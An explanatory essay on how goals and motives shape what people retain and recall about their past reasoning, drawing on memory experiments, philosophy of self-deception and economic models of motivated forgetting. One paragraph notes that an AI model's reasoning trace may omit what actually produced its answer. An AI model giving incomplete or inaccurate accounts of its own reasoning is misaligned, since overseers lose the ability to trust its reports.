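# How goals bias memory and reports of one's own past reasoning

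## What a report about past reasoning is, and where it can go wrong

An introspective report is an agent's own account of its mental states or reasoning. Some reports concern the present ("I'm leaning towards no") and others concern the past ("I said no because of the commute"). Reports about past reasoning depend on memory, but people store only some of their thoughts and can recall only some of those at any given time. If people tend to store or recall the thoughts that suit their goals, their explanations of their earlier conclusions may be biased in the same way, even when they are sincere.

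In this invented example, a firm offers Nadia, a software engineer, a job in March leading a team of eight. She thinks about it for a week, writes a page of notes and turns the offer down. In the notes she lists an eighty-minute commute, her worry that she would be bad at managing people, and a rumour that the firm has lost a large customer. Beside the rumour she writes "20% chance of layoffs?". In September the firm lays off a third of its staff. In November a friend asks why she said no, and Nadia answers that the commute was absurd and that anyone could see the firm was in trouble. She doesn't mention managing people.

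Nadia's answer in November is the introspective report. Her notes are the record, meaning independent evidence of what she did or considered, which someone can use to check the report. The report omits her worry about managing people, and it describes layoffs as something anyone could see, although she put the chance at one in five in her notes. A stranger who read both would know that her account is inaccurate, but not what had gone wrong.

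### Five ways the account can fail

1. Nadia never had access to the reason. Perhaps the interviewer's manner put her off the firm and she never noticed that it had.
2. She had access to the reason in March but did not retain it. Retention is what survives of an episode after a person has taken it in, whether or not they ever call it up.
3. She retained the reason but did not recall it. Recall is what she produces from what she retained when someone asks or reminds her.
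4. She filled a gap by reconstruction, which means drawing on general knowledge, present beliefs or a picture of herself. She knows that she hates long commutes and she now knows that the firm was failing, so those must have been her reasons.
5. She remembered the worry perfectly well in November and chose not to say so.

Several of these can happen at once, and reconstruction usually follows an earlier loss. Reconstruction can also give the right answer, as it does with the commute. In the bad case, called confabulation, someone makes up an explanation to fill a gap without realizing it. If the interviewer's manner really decided the matter, Nadia's whole answer in November is a confabulation, and her notes in March may have been one too.

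Experiments have long supported the distinction between retaining information and recalling it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, had people learn lists of 12, 24 or 48 words that belonged to named categories, then tested them with or without the category names in view. People recalled more words with the names, and the advantage grew with the length of the list. Many of the words that people failed to recall unaided were therefore still in memory. Koriat (2000) uses the same terms to make the general point that far more information is available in memory than is accessible at any one moment. He cites a later experiment by Tulving in which people studied one list and took three recall tests in a row, and only about half the words were recalled on all three.

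One question from one friend is therefore a poor measure of what Nadia has retained. If the friend had asked "weren't you nervous about managing people?", she might have said yes at once. But her yes would be hard to interpret, because she could be agreeing out of politeness or because being nervous sounds like her. Psychologists deal with this by mixing real items with false ones and asking people which are real.

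Green, Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Forgotten but not Gone*, did this with criticism. Some participants read 32 short descriptions of behaviour, half flattering and half not, and imagined that people who knew them well had described them this way. Others read the same descriptions about a stranger called Chris. After a short distraction, everyone wrote down what they remembered, then sorted the 32 old descriptions from 32 new ones. In the free recall test, people remembered less of the serious criticism when it was about themselves than when it was about Chris, an effect the researchers call mnemic neglect. The difference disappeared in the sorting test, so people had kept the criticism in memory but could not, or at least did not, recall it unprompted.

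Two details complicate that reading. When Green and colleagues compared the groups directly, people were somewhat less ready to say they had seen a serious criticism before if it concerned themselves, although they could tell old sentences from new just as well. That looks like a small reluctance to admit having seen the criticism, on top of a failure to recall it. The broader statistical analysis did not detect this difference, so it is the weaker of the findings. The same researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which mnemic neglect appeared when people had eight seconds to read each sentence but not when they had two. They think the recall failure begins during reading, when people with time to spare think about everything except the threatening sentences and so have fewer ways to retrieve those sentences later.

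Withholding one's real reasons is the most familiar failure and in some ways the hardest to establish. Johns, in *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, cites the view that most people who leave a job voluntarily keep their real reasons to themselves. Yet about 90% of the 57 Australian practitioners who answered her survey thought departing employees were at least somewhat honest with them. The survey measured the interviewers' impressions, and interviewers seldom have an independent record of why someone resigned.

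The same problem arises in public cases. Patihis, Cloud and Nguyen, in *Lessons for Future Research*, mention the American newsreader Brian Williams, whose account of coming under fire in a helicopter in Iraq in 2003 was apparently wrong. They say that ambition or some other motive may have contributed to a false memory, or that he may have knowingly misrepresented the event.

### Memory that serves a goal and memory that flatters

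Goal-relevant memory favours material that bears on the agent's goals, whether or not it flatters the agent. Motivated memory is retention or recall that favours what the agent would like to be true, usually about itself. The two are easy to confuse because they very often predict the same thing. For example, a person trying to impress an employer has a use for their successes and also enjoys remembering them.

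Goal-relevant memory and motivated memory should differ in someone whose goal is to find her own mistakes. Suppose Nadia notices that she keeps turning down promotions, and wants to stop. Her worry about managing people is now the most useful line in her notes, and still the least flattering. She should remember that line best if her memory is goal-relevant, and worst if it is motivated.

The closest experimental match comes from research on criticism. *Mnemic Neglect* (Sedikides, Green and colleagues, 2016) reviews an experiment in which participants made sentences out of jumbled words. Some got words about self-improvement ("improved", "aspirations"), and the rest got neutral words. Everyone then read what they believed were personality test results, either their own or those of someone called Chris, and later tried to recall them.

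| Words in the first task | Serious criticism of oneself recalled | Same criticism of Chris recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 27% | 35% |
| Self-improvement | 39% | 36% |

People remembered more of the criticism of themselves once they had improvement in mind, but how much they remembered about Chris barely changed.

Other experiments in the review support the same conclusion. People who had read that personality traits are fixed for life recalled 18% of the serious criticisms of themselves and 32% of those of Chris, while people who had read that traits change recalled 26% and 32%. People also remembered more criticism when it supposedly came from a close friend or partner (35%) than when it came from a stranger (29%). Sedikides and Green (2009) describe this as a switch between goals, in which people protect themselves by default but seek useful criticism when circumstances call for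 it.

The people who built the mnemic neglect model also wrote these reviews, so evidence from a largely separate group is useful. Kappes, Oettingen and Pak (2012), in *Mental Contrasting and the Self-Regulation of Responding to Negative Feedback*, asked 153 female students to name their most important problem with other people and say how likely it was to end well. The students all received the same invented feedback on their social skills, which included three strengths, three weaknesses and some filler. On average, they recalled 2.0 of the strengths and 1.5 of the weaknesses, so their recall favored the flattering feedback.

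But one group had alternated between writing about the future they wanted and the obstacles in its way, which tends to commit people to goals they think they can reach. In that group, the more a student expected to succeed, the more of her weaknesses she recalled. Students who wrote only about the future they wanted, or only about the obstacles, showed no such relation. The researchers assigned the writing exercise at random but only measured expectations, so hopeful students may differ from doubtful ones in other ways. Still, I find these results hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply forget bad news.

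Nadia's other error, about the layoffs, may have nothing to do with her goals. Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember an earlier judgement as closer to the known outcome than it was, and it can occur without a motive. Nadia knows what happened in September, so when she tries to recall what she thought in March, she starts from what she believes about the firm now and doesn't adjust enough for what she has learned since.

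If a second engineer, Omar, took the same job, lost it, and now also remembers thinking that layoffs were likely, his memory has shifted in the same direction as Nadia's, even though the shift makes him look foolish and her look shrewd. Motives can add to the effect, and Patihis and colleagues point to earlier studies that link motivation to hindsight bias. But nobody could tell from Nadia's answer alone how much of her shift, if any, came from wanting to look shrewd.

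### The changed-direction test

An inaccurate report shows goal-linked distortion only if the error changes direction when the agent's goal changes and everything else stays the same.

Suppose we could run Nadia's year twice, with the same notes, news in September and eight months' delay. In the first run she wants to think of herself as a good judge of companies, and in the second she wants to work out why she avoids promotion. If she plays down the worry about managing people in the first run and exaggerates it in the second, the error depends on her goal. If she leaves the worry out both times, ordinary forgetting could explain the omission.

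An error that both runs share can hide the effect of the goal. Suppose Nadia's estimate was 20%, but she remembers it as 45% when she wants to look shrewd and as 30% when she wants to find fault with herself. With no stake in the matter, she would remember 38%. Hindsight can explain why all three figures are too high. Only the shifts away from 38% count as goal-linked, which is why it helps to have a comparison group with no stake in the answer.

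Passing the test shows that the goal influenced the report, but not at which stage. A liar's report passes because lies change with what the liar wants. A sincere confabulator's report also passes if her picture of herself changes with her aims. Identifying the stage takes further work, such as giving reminders, mixing true items with false ones, or removing any reason to conceal.

Patihis and colleagues came close to running this test on people, and their result is a reason for caution. In their first experiment, with 205 students, some read that a strong drive to achieve leads to a happier and richer life, and others read the opposite. The researchers then falsely told all of them that software had identified an unlikely childhood achievement, such as inventing an important device, as probably theirs. On an eight-point scale, confidence that the event had happened rose by 3.45 points among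 students whose drive the researchers had tried to raise and by 3.09 among those whose drive they had tried to lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The null result is not very strong either, because the reading shifted only one of the two measures of achievement motivation. A second experiment again found no overall effect of motivation, though motivation interacted with the false suggestion. The researchers think nobody has yet firmly established that motives cause memory distortion. Goals may affect what people leave out more readily than what they invent, which would reconcile this with the research on criticism, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that.

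### Checking what someone did and checking why

Actions leave traces that do not depend on anyone's memory. Nadia's email turning down the job is dated, and the offer letter states the salary. If she misremembers the date or the salary, she can look it up in a minute.

Reasons leave a record only if somebody writes them down at the time, and that record is itself an introspective report, only made earlier. Nadia's notes are good evidence that she considered the commute in March, but much weaker evidence that it influenced her, or how much. A gap in the notes doesn't prove much either, since she may have had a thought and not written it down.

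This is a large part of why so much of the controlled evidence concerns material that researchers supplied. In the mnemic neglect experiments, the researchers know every sentence a participant read, and Sedikides and colleagues count it as an advantage that this avoids relying on a selective sample of events from the participant's life. But recalling a stock criticism a few minutes after reading it is very different from recalling one's own argument after eight months, which is the case that matters here.

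The question also arises for AI systems, because developers train them toward particular outcomes and users ask them to explain what they did. Many language models write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working toward an answer. Developers can log this trace word for word and compare it with what the model reports later. The trace is a far fuller record than Nadia's page of notes, but it too can omit what actually produced the answer.

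## Philosophical accounts of motivated memory

Philosophers suspected that people forget in self-serving ways long before psychologists tested the idea. In aphorism 68 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche described a man who remembers doing something but is too proud to believe he could have done it, until eventually "the memory yields".

Nietzsche does not say what it means for memory to yield. The man might lose the memory, keep it but stop calling it to mind, or call it to mind but no longer believe it. Losing it is a failure of retention, and not calling it to mind is a failure of recall. Disbelieving it is neither, because he still has the memory and could report it, perhaps as something he must have dreamt.

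Sigmund Freud's theory of repression is mostly about recall. The encyclopedia entry *Repression* describes it as the process by which a person keeps thoughts, images and memories out of consciousness because they are incompatible with the ego, roughly the part of the mind a person takes to be himself. Freud first described repression in connection with hysteria and later gave it a role in ordinary mental life. He held that repressed material survives and keeps affecting what people do. On his view, the worry about managing people that Nadia wrote down in March could still be intact in November, and could even steer her answer towards the commute.

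She would leave the reason out of what she tells her friend whether she had repressed it or forgotten it, so her account can't show which happened. Mnemic neglect also looks like repression, but Green and colleagues attribute it to how people first read the criticism. That explanation doesn't require a force that pushes the memory away.

### Deceiving oneself on purpose

Most later philosophers have approached motivated memory through self-deception, in which a person has a motive to believe something false and comes to believe it despite evidence against it. The obvious model is lying to someone else, where the liar knows the truth and intends the victim to believe otherwise. If the liar and the victim are the same person, two puzzles follow, which Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, calls static and dynamic. The static puzzle is that the self-deceiver seems to believe and disbelieve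 the same thing at the same time. The dynamic puzzle is that the plan to deceive should fail, because the victim knows about it.

Intentionalists keep the model and try to solve the puzzles. In *Deception and Division*, Davidson (1985) imagines Carlos, who is about to take a driving test. Carlos has failed twice and his instructor has been discouraging, but he knows the examiner and trusts his own charm. He sees that the evidence as a whole points to failure, but the thought of failing again is painful, so he has a motive to believe he will pass. He pushes the unfavorable evidence into the background, dwells on the favorable evidence, and comes to believe that he will pass.

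Carlos deceives himself, in Davidson's sense, because his belief that he will probably fail leads him to do something with the intention of believing the opposite, and because he keeps that belief alongside the new one. He may do no more than turn his attention elsewhere. He breaks a rule he normally follows, the requirement of total evidence, by believing what a convenient part of his evidence supports rather than what all of it supports. Davidson explains how the two beliefs survive together by supposing a boundary in the mind between them. He means that Carlos never considers them side by side, because he would then lose one of them. The boundary does not imply a second self with its own plans.

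The philosopher David Pears suggested that a self-deceiver must forget, or otherwise hide from himself, how he came to his belief. Davidson agrees that Carlos would like to do this, and that if he managed it he would clearly have succeeded in deceiving himself. But a man who has forgotten the unfavorable evidence is no longer irrational, because his beliefs are consistent, even though he is wrong. In the cases that interest Davidson, the comforting belief is unstable because events or memory keep threatening it, so the self-deceiver "cannot afford to forget" the evidence that led him to deceive himself.

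In a later essay, *Who is Fooled?*, Davidson considers complete forgetting. The columnist William Safire had written that Ronald Reagan lied to himself about offering Iran arms in exchange for hostages. Davidson considers the possibility that Reagan did this so well that he no longer remembered the deal, and so was sincere when he denied it to investigators. But if Reagan misled himself in order to mislead them, he used his future self to pass on in good faith what he knew to be false. Davidson finds it hard to see any excuse in that, though he does not claim to know Reagan's motive, which may have been vanity. The example shows that a speaker can be sincere in giving a false explanation and still be to blame for the error, a distinction people tend to miss when they judge explanations.

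Other intentionalists avoid the boundary by spreading the deception over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) credits this approach to Roy Sorensen and José Luis Bermúdez and illustrates it with an official who has broken the law. She destroys the records, plants false emails and diary entries, and counts on forgetting that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she consults her forgeries and sincerely believes she was never involved. In a milder case from Mele, a forgetful prankster named Ike writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing that he wasn't. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it.

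No one in these stories has to hold contradictory beliefs at once. The forgetting isn't biased either, since Ike relies on normal memory decay, which would have erased an unflattering day just as readily. His goal affects his memory only through what he wrote down. Checking his report against his record wouldn't reveal the error, because the two agree and both are false.

The approach is less convincing as an account of everyday self-deception, though. Mele accepts that Ike deceives himself on purpose but thinks Ike's case is remote from the usual ones, such as a parent who can't see that their child is using drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that self-deception often seems to happen instantly, and that many slow cases lack the inner tension people associate with self-deception.

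### Desire without a plan

Mele thinks both puzzles come from taking the comparison with lying too seriously. On his account a person has deceived herself in acquiring a belief if four things are true:

1. The belief is false.
2. She treats the relevant evidence in a way that her motives bias.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

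These conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary, and none requires an intention to deceive. A desire can bias a person's beliefs in several ways. It can make them misread evidence, as when Don, an academic, decides that the referees who rejected his paper missed a subtle point. It can also shift their attention away from unpleasant facts, or lead them to look for support where they expect to find it.

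Ordinary biases affect memory even when no motivation is involved. People remember vivid information better than dull information, and when they test a hypothesis, they search their memories more for cases that fit it than for cases that don't. Mele suggests that a desire can trigger these biases. If Nadia hopes that she is a good judge of companies, that hypothesis occurs to her first, she searches for memories that fit it, and she finds the rumour about the lost customer, all without having to decide to overlook anything.

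Mele finds one experiment especially persuasive, though it concerns belief rather than memory. The psychologist Ziva Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine gave women a disease associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction. When the article described only modest dangers, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were no less convinced than those who consumed little. A motive evidently affected how the women judged the article, but the results can be explained without assuming that they first believed it and then talked themselves out of it.

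Bermúdez objects that desire alone cannot explain why people become biased about some of the things they want to be true but not others. He called this the selectivity problem in a 2000 paper and again in *Self-deception and Selectivity* (2017), where he argues that only an intention to acquire the belief can solve it.

Don illustrates the difficulty. Before he submitted the paper, he may have wanted it to be ready as much as he later wanted the referees to be wrong, and his evidence for each belief may have been about equally strong. Yet he spent another week looking for mistakes before submitting, and fooled himself only after the rejection. Mele replies that Don may at first have also wanted to avoid sending off a paper that wasn't ready. After the rejection, he had little to lose by being wrong about the referees. In general, we would expect people to be more biased when they have less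 to lose by a mistake.

Marko Jurjako argued that the objection also applies to accounts based on intention, since they must explain why a desire produces an intention to believe in one case but not in another. Bermúdez answers that an intention can arise from how someone sees a situation, without any deliberation. A husband may see trusting his wife as an act of loyalty, and form the intention to go on believing in her because he wants to be loyal. This answer is plausible, but it brings the two sides much closer together, because such an intention looks less like a plan and more like the motivated attention that Mele describes. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, takes a middle position, holding that people end up deceived through things they do intentionally, but without intending to deceive themselves.

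For selective memory, the dispute matters mainly because the accounts predict different responses to a reminder. Suppose the friend asks Nadia outright whether she was nervous about managing people. If she resembles Carlos, the worry still bothers her, so she should become uneasy or change the subject. If she resembles the official, who arranged to forget, she should be surprised. If Mele is right about her, the question will often bring the worry back, although she may then explain it away. Mele's answer about Don suggests also checking what happens when a mistake would have worse consequences. Nadia should search her memory more evenly if she is about to decide on a second offer to lead a team.

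The philosophers did not offer these accounts as experimental predictions. The mnemic neglect results fit Mele's account reasonably well, but they provide little evidence about the official's case because participants did not have months to forget.

### What counts as a distorted memory

Whether a motive has distorted a memory also depends on what remembering is. In *Remembering* (1966), C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher defended a causal theory, on which a person remembers an event only if she experienced it, now represents it with reasonable accuracy, and does so because the experience left a trace in her that helps to produce that representation. She need not realize that she is remembering. They imagine a painter who believes he is inventing a farmyard scene but is reproducing one he saw as a child.

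On this theory, an account of the past can be accurate without being a memory. Suppose Nadia no longer has any memory trace of the worry she had in March, and her friend reads it to her from the notes. If she repeats it next week, her account of March will be accurate, but she will be remembering what her friend told her. The theory also implies that even when recall is selective, each reason Nadia does recall may be accurate and properly connected to March.

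Constructive theories start from evidence that people build memories afresh when they recall them. In *Is Memory for Remembering?* (2014), Felipe De Brigard argues that ordinary misremembering is too common and too systematic to be a malfunction. He thinks remembering is one function of a larger system that also imagines what might happen and what could have happened but didn't. Kourken Michaelian goes further in *Mental Time Travel* (2016), arguing that to remember is to imagine an episode from one's own past using a reliable system. On his view, a memory need not contain anything retained from the original experience.

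The theories disagree about whether Nadia remembers thinking about her commute in March. Suppose she no longer has any trace of that thought, and her mind supplies it because she has always hated long journeys. Martin and Deutscher would deny that she remembers it, even though she did think about it. Michaelian could allow that she remembers it, provided the process that produced the apparent memory is usually accurate. On his view, a motive does harm when it makes that process less reliable. On De Brigard's view, a memory can be false while the system that produced it is working normally, so a finding that goals change what people remember would not show that their memory systems were malfunctioning.

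The changed-direction test for goal-linked distortion works the same way whichever theory is right. The causal theory matters afterwards, when someone wants to know whether a true item in the report came from the original episode or from a good guess.

### An argument from biased memory to biased reports

Put together, these ideas suggest a general argument for distrusting people's explanations of how they reached a conclusion:

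1. A person's account of her past reasoning rests on her memory of it.
2. Her memory favours material that serves her present goals.
3. Material that serves her present goals is not a fair sample of what moved her at the time.
4. She does not correct for the imbalance.
5. So her account misrepresents what moved her, and leans towards her present goals.

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) gives a reason to doubt premise 1. Moran argues that people do not normally learn what they believe by observing themselves. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you consider the weather, and in answering you commit yourself to a view. Moran is mainly concerned with present attitudes, but one can extend the point to reasons. When Nadia tells her friend that the commute was absurd, she may be standing by her decision and giving the best case for it, not reporting how she reasoned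 in March.

People do this. But her friend asked why she *said* no, and nothing she commits herself to in November can change what moved her in March. Showing her the notes would help reveal which she meant. She was offering history if she answers "oh, so it was mostly the managing", and a justification if she answers that the commute was a good reason whatever she wrote. Moran's point therefore limits premise 1 to accounts that people offer as history. It also shows another way that goals can bias what people report, because a speaker who slides from history to justification will cite the reasons she endorses today.

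Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people have no direct access to their own judgements and decisions, even as they make them. They infer these from inner speech, mental images, feelings, behaviour and circumstances, using the same ability they use to interpret other people. If he is right, Nadia's notes in March were already an interpretation of her own thinking, and she may accurately remember an interpretation that was wrong.

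An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky shows how this could happen. Participants held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could stand it. The experimenters then told some groups that an increase in tolerance would indicate a healthy heart, told others that a decrease would, and had them all repeat the test. Participants tried to shift their tolerance in the healthy direction, but most denied it. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele argues that those who sincerely denied trying need not have believed this at any level. In his view, they wanted a good result and knew what would count as one, and that was enough to affect when they pulled their arms out. If he is right, they had no accurate memory of trying that a motive could have distorted.

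Carruthers's view weakens the case that goals bias memory more than the case that they bias reports. Suppose Nadia's goal changes only after March, and her account changes with it. Her interpretation in March was the same either way, so it can't explain the difference. But she might have remembered everything she noticed in March and interpreted it differently in November. A changed account therefore leaves open whether her goal affected what she recalled or how she interpreted it.

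Unwelcome memories and beliefs are a problem for premise 2. On Davidson's account, Carlos keeps the unfavorable evidence in mind. Mele's *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2000) also describes "twisted" self-deception, in which someone believes what he wants to be false. A jealous husband, for example, may become convinced on flimsy evidence that his wife is having an affair. One could say that his goal is to avoid being made a fool of, and that remembering each of her late evenings serves it. But with enough ingenuity one can find a goal for any memory to serve, and premise 2 is uninformative if we allow this. The remedy is to identify the goal before looking at what the person remembers. Researchers can do this in experiments by assigning the goal, but it is rarely possible when interpreting a single life.

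Premise 3 is false for some people. If Nadia wanted short working days in March and still wants them in November, the commute fits her present goal and was also one of her original reasons. A memory biased towards her present goals would then favour her real reasons too, and might reflect them more accurately than a random selection from her notes. The premise is most plausible when her goal has changed or had no part in the original decision. For example, wanting to look shrewd about the layoffs had no part in it, because there had been no layoffs when she decided.

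Even if premises 2 and 3 are both true, the report may seem to contain nothing false. The commute was eighty minutes, and Nadia did object to it. The report leaves things out, but no account of a week's thinking could include everything.

Mele gives an example of motivated memory, although he uses it for another purpose. Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father died some months ago, likes to remember the times when he played with her, and turns her mind away from the many times when he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. In this way she comes to believe, falsely, that he cared for her more than for anyone else. Her error comes from treating real memories as representative, and she never intended to mislead herself.

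Explanations can lead to the same mistake. Someone who asks "why did you say no?" normally assumes that the answer includes the reasons that mattered most, so leaving out the main one misleads them even if every sentence is true. How much it misleads them depends on how much more often some kinds of reason are left out than others. If Nadia had said that the commute was one of several reasons, the omission would have done much less harm. The objection therefore works for accounts presented as partial, but fails for those presented, even implicitly, as the whole explanation.

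The case against premise 4 is that people know about this weakness and sometimes allow for it. Don rereads the referees' comments a few weeks later, when he is calmer, and sees that they were right. Davidson quotes the critic Frank Kermode on catching oneself wavering over a celebrated poem and briefly suspecting that it doesn't deserve its reputation. A person who notices this happening can stop and check their judgment.

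Correcting an account of the past is harder than this suggests. Don still had the comments in front of him, but Nadia would have to allow for reasons that do not come to mind, without knowing how many there are or which way they pointed. A general awareness of bias does not seem to help much either. Mele cites a survey of a million American high school students in which a quarter placed themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others, so at least 24 out of every 25 in that group were wrong. He notes that some may not have been entirely sincere, and the survey asked about traits, not memories. Premise 4 is most secure when someone is casually answering a friend, and least secure when she has kept her notes and has a reason to read them.

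### When a distorted memory does some good

Lisa Bortolotti thinks the argument is too simple because it treats distortion purely as a loss. She calls a false or badly supported belief "epistemically innocent" if it gives a person a significant benefit in knowledge or understanding that they could not have got another way. In *The Epistemic Innocence of Clinical Memory Distortions* (2018), she and Ema Sullivan-Bissett apply the idea to people with dementia and other serious memory impairments. Telling a partly mistaken story about their life may help someone remember the true parts. It also keeps them talking to other people, who give them information they would not get if they fell silent.

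Davidson made a looser point of this kind when he wrote that self-deception is often benign, and that parents and teachers who overrate their pupils' intelligence probably encourage learning more often than not. Bortolotti's claim is stricter, because the benefit must be to knowledge and there must be no better alternative. The second condition limits where the claim applies. A woman with dementia may have no more accurate story to tell, but Nadia has a page of notes and could get the same confidence and the same conversation with her friend from a version that mentions her worry.

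The benefit also goes mainly to the person who tells the story. Suppose the woman with dementia tells her daughter, wrongly, that she sold the family house because she could no longer manage the stairs. Telling this story may do her good, and the daughter may be right not to correct her. But if the daughter needs to know why her mother sold the house, she should still look for the letters from the bank.

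## Models of how goals shape what is kept and recalled

The argument for distrusting people's explanations assumes that people are more likely to remember material that serves their goals. Psychologists and economists have modelled how this could happen, and their models predict different effects on what people report.

### Conway's self-memory system

The psychologist Martin Conway gave goals a central place in his theory of autobiographical memory (memory of one's own life). Conway and Pleydell-Pearce (2000), in *The construction of autobiographical memories in the self-memory system*, argued that people assemble each memory when they need it, from knowledge at several levels of detail, rather than storing finished memories of events. When Nadia thinks back to the job offer, she might draw on a period of her life ("when I was at my old firm"), a kind of event ("job interviews") and a few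 details of one afternoon.

In this theory, a "working self" controls the assembly. It consists of a person's currently active goals and the mental processes used to pursue them. During an event, these goals direct attention, which helps determine what enters memory. Later, they shape the cues the person uses to search her memory, and they can keep unhelpful material out of mind.

Conway, Singer and Tagini (2004) revise the theory in *The Self and Autobiographical Memory*, describing two competing demands on memory. One is correspondence, or matching what happened. Someone who couldn't remember locking the front door would keep going back to lock it. The other is coherence, or fitting a stable picture of oneself. They suggest that a man who sees himself as practical rather than intellectual may find it easier to recall the bad parts of university.

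Conway and colleagues expect correspondence to matter most at first, while a person still needs to keep track of what she is doing. Most of the detailed memories then disappear, many perhaps during the next night's sleep. The few that remain become attached to longer-lasting knowledge about her life and from then on mainly serve coherence. On this view, Nadia's memory of her reasons should have been most accurate while the decision was still open. By November she had no practical use for the details, and her account mostly had to fit her idea of herself.

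A memory can fit a person's self-image without being flattering. If Nadia thinks she is bad with people, her worry about managing a team fits that self-image and should come to mind easily. Conway's theory therefore predicts goal-relevant memory more directly than motivated memory.

The theory is so broad that it is hard to test. It can explain an accurate memory by correspondence and a distorted one by coherence, so a researcher has to say beforehand which should have more influence. Much of the supporting evidence also concerns how people organize memories, not whether they distort them. *Understanding the relationship between self and memory through the IAM task* (Rathbone and Moulin, 2024) reviews experiments in which people complete the sentence "I am..." several times and then recall events connected with each answer. Of 3,592 memories, 32% came from the first five years or so after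 the person took on the identity named in the answer.

Some of this clustering is unsurprising, since a man's memories of being a grandfather will mostly begin with his first grandchild. The memories also clustered for traits such as being a worrier, which is more interesting. But a person could organize her memories around her identity and still remember each event accurately.

### Searching memory for support

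Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, rather than simply believing what they like. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have retrieved only part of what they know, or that a different goal would have led them to retrieve a different part.

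People can shift their view of themselves toward what they want to believe, but only as far as they can find memories that make a convincing case for it. Kunda describes an experiment in which researchers led some introverts and extraverts to believe that extraversion was an advantage, and led others to believe that introversion was. Both introverts and extraverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the advantage, but the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

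Kunda was writing about how people reach conclusions, but Nadia faces a similar task when someone asks her to explain a past decision she would like to defend. Kunda's limit should then do more to keep her from inventing reasons than from omitting them. She needs some real support for the claim that she chose well, and the commute provides it, but nothing makes her look for the reasons that would weaken her case.

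Kunda's account is mostly about what people retrieve, while Conway's also covers what they take in. A reminder is therefore more likely to bring back Nadia's missing worry if Kunda is right.

### How selective retention changes the balance

A difference in retention could distort an account that contains no false statements. Suppose that Omar, the engineer who took the job, weighed six reasons for taking it and four against, so 60% of his reasons were in favour. He wants to believe he chose sensibly, and he retains 80% of the reasons in favour but only 40% of those against. If he can recall everything he has retained, he will recall on average 4.8 reasons for and 1.6 against, which raises the share in favour to 75%.

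| Retention of reasons for | Retention of reasons against | Average number recalled, for and against | How favourable the case looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.0 and 2.0 | 60% |
| 80% | 40% | 4.8 and 1.6 | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 2.4 and 3.2 | 43% |

In the first row, Omar forgets half of everything, so the balance of reasons stays the same. The last row applies the changed-direction test by giving him the goal of finding flaws in his decision. This swaps the two rates, and the same ten reasons now look like a case against the job.

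The balance of reasons Omar recalls depends only on the ratio between the two retention rates. The true odds are six to four, or 1.5 to one. He retains reasons in favour at twice the rate of reasons against, which doubles the odds he recalls to three to one. Rates of 100% and 50% would give the same result, as would 20% and 10%. A person with an excellent memory can therefore give as lopsided an account as someone who has forgotten nearly everything.

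Omar can correct for this if he knows the true retention rates. Dividing 4.8 by 0.8 gives six favourable reasons, and dividing 1.6 by 0.4 gives four unfavourable ones, so he gets back to 60%. But suppose he knows that he forgets unwelcome reasons more easily, yet thinks he retains 60% of them rather than 40%. He then divides 1.6 by 0.6, gets about 2.7, and concludes that the case was 69% favourable, which removes less than half of the error.

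Knowing only that he has forgotten something doesn't help him much. If he remembers that there were ten reasons, notices that three or four are missing, and assumes he forgot both kinds at the same rate, he will scale up both sides by the same factor and still arrive at 75%.

The correction also works only on average. If Omar forgets each reason independently, there is a 13% chance that he will recall none of the four reasons against the job. Zero divided by any retention rate is still zero, so he would estimate that there were never any reasons against it. He needs a different method for that case.

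### When no bad news comes to mind

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, provide one. They consider a person who may have received bad news about her ability and later has to decide whether to attempt something difficult. They write *q* for the prior chance that there was no bad news, and λ for the chance that she recalls bad news if there was any. They assume that people can lose memories but cannot invent them, so if she recalls bad news, there was some. If she recalls none, she should apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

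chance that there was no bad news = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − λ))

Suppose half of 100 trainee managers received a complaint from their team, so *q* is 0.5, and λ is 0.3. Of the 50 who received a complaint, 15 recall it and 35 have forgotten it. The other 50 never received one. So 85 trainees recall no complaint, and 50 of them (59%) in fact received none.

*Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) describes λ in words as the chance of forgetting, but its formula uses λ as the chance of recalling, as the original paper does. Following the wording would give 77% in this example instead of 59%.

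A person who ignores her own forgetting will treat the lack of bad memories as proof that there was no bad news. To represent this, Bénabou and Tirole multiply the second term in the denominator by π, which measures how far she allows for forgetting. When π is 1, she allows for it fully and the formula is unchanged, but when π is 0, the term disappears and she is certain that there was no complaint. A trainee with a π of 0.5 would put the chance that there was no complaint at 74%.

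Whether people know how much they forget affects who misjudges their chances and by how much. Suppose a trainee's first big project has an 80% chance of success if she received no complaint and a 40% chance if she did. Of the 85 trainees who recall no complaint, 50 never received one and 35 forgot one. If they know how much they forget, all 85 will put their chance of success at about 64%. The 35 are then too confident by about 24 percentage points, and the 50 are not confident enough by about 16 points, because they can't rule out having forgotten a complaint. These errors cancel out across the group. If the trainees ignore their forgetting, all 85 say 80%. The 50 are then right, but the 35 are too confident by 40 points, so the group is too confident on average.

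### Why forgetting might pay

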